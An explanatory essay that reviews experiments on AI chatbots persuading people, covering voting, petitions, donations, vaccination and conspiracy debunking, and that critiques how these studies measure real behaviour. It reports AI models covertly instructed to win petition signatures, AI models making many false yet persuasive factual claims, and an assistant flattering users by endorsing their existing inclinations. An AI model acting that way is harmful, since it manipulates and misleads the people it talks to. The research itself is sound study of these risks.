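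The researchers also note that the US effect is larger than the average effect of political advertising. This comparison overstates the margin, because 2.88 points is the difference between the effects of chatbots advocating for opposing candidates. In the peer review file, the researchers concede that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, especially in the US race. They also expect campaigns to face a major challenge in getting voters to engage with a chatbot at all, particularly supporters of the other side.

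In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle (2025) notes that AI moved opinion on specific issues by roughly 10 points in both papers. Its effects on views of candidates were smaller and less consistent, and it persuaded only people who had initially opposed the candidate. This fits earlier research, which often found that US campaigns had no persuasive effect on average. Argyle worries more about misinformation. Depending on the model, between 15% and 40% of the factual claims in the UK study were probably false, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

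Argyle also judged AI to be a very good persuader on the average political issue, but probably not a superhuman one. Newer evidence contradicts the second judgment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI shifted opinion on UK policies by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The study measured attitudes to policies, so Argyle's point about candidates still stands.

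An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that the study had made "no direct assessment of real behavior (e.g., actual turnout or donation patterns)". The researchers replied that they had debriefed participants before the election for ethical reasons, explicitly to avoid influencing how anyone voted. They added a passage to the article acknowledging that they had examined only self-reports, and agreed that future work should measure behavior.

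This is a sound reason for not trying to change real votes. It also means that checking turnout would have been of little use, because the debriefing could have explained a finding of no effect. The researchers conclude that dialogues can "meaningfully change voters' attitudes and voting intentions", which is within what they measured. Elsewhere they go further and suggest that such models could influence election outcomes if campaigns used them at scale. This assumes that people who name a different candidate right after a chat will still do so on election day, and that they will turn out. The US recontact results give only mixed support for the first assumption, and the experiments did not test the second.

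Researchers could test for an effect on turnout with public records, which show who voted in US elections. Because ballots are secret, measuring an effect on vote choice would probably require offering a chatbot in some randomly chosen precincts and comparing the official results with those in other precincts.

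## Experiments and settings that show what people do

The *Nature* referee objected to the lack of data on recorded actions, such as turnout or donations. Some experiments published in 2026 do record what people did. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a seven-minute conversation with an AI made people much more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers conclude that studying attitudes alone may give a misleading picture of how AI affects behavior.

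### How the researchers recorded a signature

The researchers recruited UK adults from a paid online panel and randomly assigned each to one of eight real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. About 80% of participants talked with an AI instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest had a control conversation about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

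Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes could go on to a petition page, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They passed the details to the petition site without storing them, so they could not check whether the names were real. Still, someone who had said yes out of politeness could easily stop before giving an email address, so a signature is better evidence than a stated intention.

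The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in Study 1 (September 2025, N = 8,000) and by 19.7 points in Study 2 (March 2026, N = 9,950). Study 2 used newer models, replaced two of the petitions and tried new persuasion strategies. The new strategies can't explain the whole increase, because one set of instructions used in both studies raised signing by about 12 points in Study 1 and 16 in Study 2.

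The effects on donations were smaller. Study 1 participants received a bonus of 50p to £4 and could give any part of it to the organization behind their petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus. They also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that earned 3p per click for the organization, but that result lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the child poverty petition. In Study 2, participants decided where to send 25p of the researchers' money, and the persuasive conversation made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the organization.

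The models' shared instructions were to win a signature, so the extra donations were at least partly a side effect. In that respect, the donations are a closer parallel to debunking than the signatures are, because DebunkBot does not ask its users to do anything.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

Study 1 tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation by combining five AI models with three sets of instructions. For each version, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. Versions that changed attitudes more showed no clear tendency to produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these versions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in Study 2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

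The difference between changing attitudes and changing behavior is clearest with factual information. In Study 1, telling the model to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount either way. In Study 2, facts were again among the best ways to change attitudes, yet they produced the smallest increase in signing, at 16.2 points, which was still about two thirds of the largest. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies freely raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

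Attitudes also changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because someone who already wants to protect trees doesn't need to be persuaded and may sign as soon as they see a petition. Hou and colleagues' vaccine trial had a similar pattern, since most of the parents were willing to vaccinate before they used the chatbot.

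### How far the challenge reaches debunking

Costello, Pennycook and Rand do not appear to have replied publicly. Rand would be well placed to reply, since he worked with four of the five petition researchers on the 2025 study of UK policy attitudes, which found information very effective.

The correlations are imprecise because so few conditions went into them. For the correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions, Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.47 to 0.55. For the eight strategies in Study 2, the interval is −0.60 to 0.79. Both intervals are compatible with a moderate positive relationship, and the second is also compatible with a strong one.

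In the researchers' favor, 15 conditions were enough to detect a strong relationship where one existed. How much participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on attitudes, and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. But the versions in Study 1 may have differed too little in their effect on signing for any correlation to appear. If most of the variation in that effect was sampling noise, the noise would pull the correlation towards zero, whatever the true relationship.

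A correlation between conditions is also weak evidence of whether people who change their minds then act on it. For example, two chatbots might each add 20 signatures per 100 users. The first persuades five opponents, who all sign, and prompts 15 existing supporters to sign. The second persuades ten opponents, who all sign, and prompts ten existing supporters to sign. Every change of mind led to a signature, but comparing the chatbots would suggest that changing minds makes no difference, because the second changed twice as many minds and got no more signatures.

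Debunking also differs from asking people to sign a petition. The petition AI asked for one specific act, which participants could perform minutes later. People mostly hope debunking will lead believers to stop doing things, such as following an account or repeating a claim, and believers would have to do this later without a prompt. DebunkBot also couldn't get its results by mobilizing people who already agreed with it, because its experiments admitted only people who leaned towards the theory. The petition experiments therefore don't show whether DebunkBot changes behavior, despite their large effects on signing.

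*Just the Facts* found that DebunkBot lowers belief much less when it can't use evidence. The petition results undermine the inference that the evidence-based version is also the best at changing what believers do, so its effect on behavior needs to be tested separately.

### Donations, and whether they last

In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

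The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (interval 1.5p to 11.6p). Because the canvassers' interval is so wide, the ratio of more than three to one is imprecise. The difference of 14.7p is estimated much more precisely (11.3p to 18.1p). The canvassers had to type every message, with copying and pasting disabled, and might have done better in person.

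The researchers had told the AI to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This complicates the idea that information changes minds but not behavior. The information that did worst in the petition experiments was about the issue, such as the case for electoral reform, and a person can accept all of it and still see no point in signing. Facts about what £1 buys bear directly on the decision to give. But this was the only strategy the AI used in the donation experiment, so we can't tell how much of its success came from the facts.

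In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. Some people may have felt that they had already done their share, which would hide a lasting change in how they saw the charity. But the effects on attitudes had faded too. In the policy experiments from the same study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

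An AI that isn't instructed to persuade may not change donations even at first. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Those who first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who consulted another participant and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a rough calculation rules out an increase of more than about £1 from the AI's advice. Yet participants had rated the AI's advice far more convincing than human advice. In 87% of the AI conversations, the model endorsed what the person was already inclined to do, which may be why people liked its advice and why it changed so little.

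### Vaccination records and turnout

Hou and colleagues checked the vaccinations in their Chinese HPV trial against official records, so the trial is a rare case of an AI chatbot with a verified effect outside a survey. Those records cover only the 18 vaccinations, 17 of them in the chatbot group. Most of the main result came from bookings, which parents reported themselves.

The short trial probably missed some later vaccinations, because the vaccine parents preferred often had a waiting list of six months or more. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the conversations. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders could have raised interest in the vaccine on their own.

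No AI-dialogue experiment published by late 2026 appears to have checked voter turnout against official records. Ash, Galletta and Opocher came closest by surveying California voters around the November 2024 election. They gave some voters BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the ballot measures, but it had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on which side they took. Because BallotBot was designed to inform, the result is weak evidence about chatbots that argue for one side.

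### Who visits DebunkBot

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from visitors to debunkbot.com, who were not paid to take part, unlike everyone in the debunking experiments. The site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first four months, though the vast majority did not finish a conversation. After talking to the AI, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% were equally certain and 17% were more certain (the figures are rounded).

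The figures are encouraging, because if the conversations did nothing, we might expect about as many people to become more certain as less certain. But there was no control group. Some of the decrease will be regression to the mean, and people who started at 100 could only stay there or go down. The 17% who became more certain are just as hard to interpret. DebunkBot may have annoyed them and so strengthened their belief, or they may have moved the slider carelessly. Some visitors were plainly joking, such as those who wrote that birds aren't real. About 6% rated their theory at 0 both before and after, so they had no belief to debunk.

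The visitors were also unlike the people debunkers would most want to reach. Of those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% leaned Republican, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Many had come to the site because of news coverage of the 2024 paper. Another 34% of visitors did not allow their data to be used, and Dollman points out that researchers would most like to study people suspicious enough to refuse. Like the experiments, the site recorded how certain people said they were but did not track what they did afterward.

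### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They ran ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ads, 73 (just under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

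Political campaigns get similar response rates, at roughly 1%. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the company Convos messaged more than a million voters during Wisconsin's Supreme Court race and had just over 10,000 conversations. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at another firm gave figures of 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The candidate Convos supported won easily, but without a comparison group we can't know whether the chatbot contributed.

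Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign ads. The comparison depends on their assumption that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world, while an ad would keep only 1%, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median guess of 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

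Their surveys also found that chatbots and ads were about equally persuasive once people had seen them. That finding is already dated, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models change attitudes more than campaign ads do. But a model's greater persuasiveness doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation with it.

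*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that this is the usual situation. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. The UK policy study by Hackenburg and colleagues fits this pattern, since talking with an AI was only 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. If a campaign contacted 1,000 people, and 100 of them would read a short message but only ten would have a conversation, the short message would have more than six times the total effect.

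This argument applies to anyone who has to recruit an audience, including the researchers behind DebunkBot, but much less to the companies that run general-purpose chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already use these chatbots each week, and someone who asks one about the moon landing has started the conversation without any advertising. Unlike DebunkBot, though, an everyday assistant usually has no explicit instructions to change the user's mind. If it behaves like the adviser in Maier and colleagues' experiment, it may just agree with the user.
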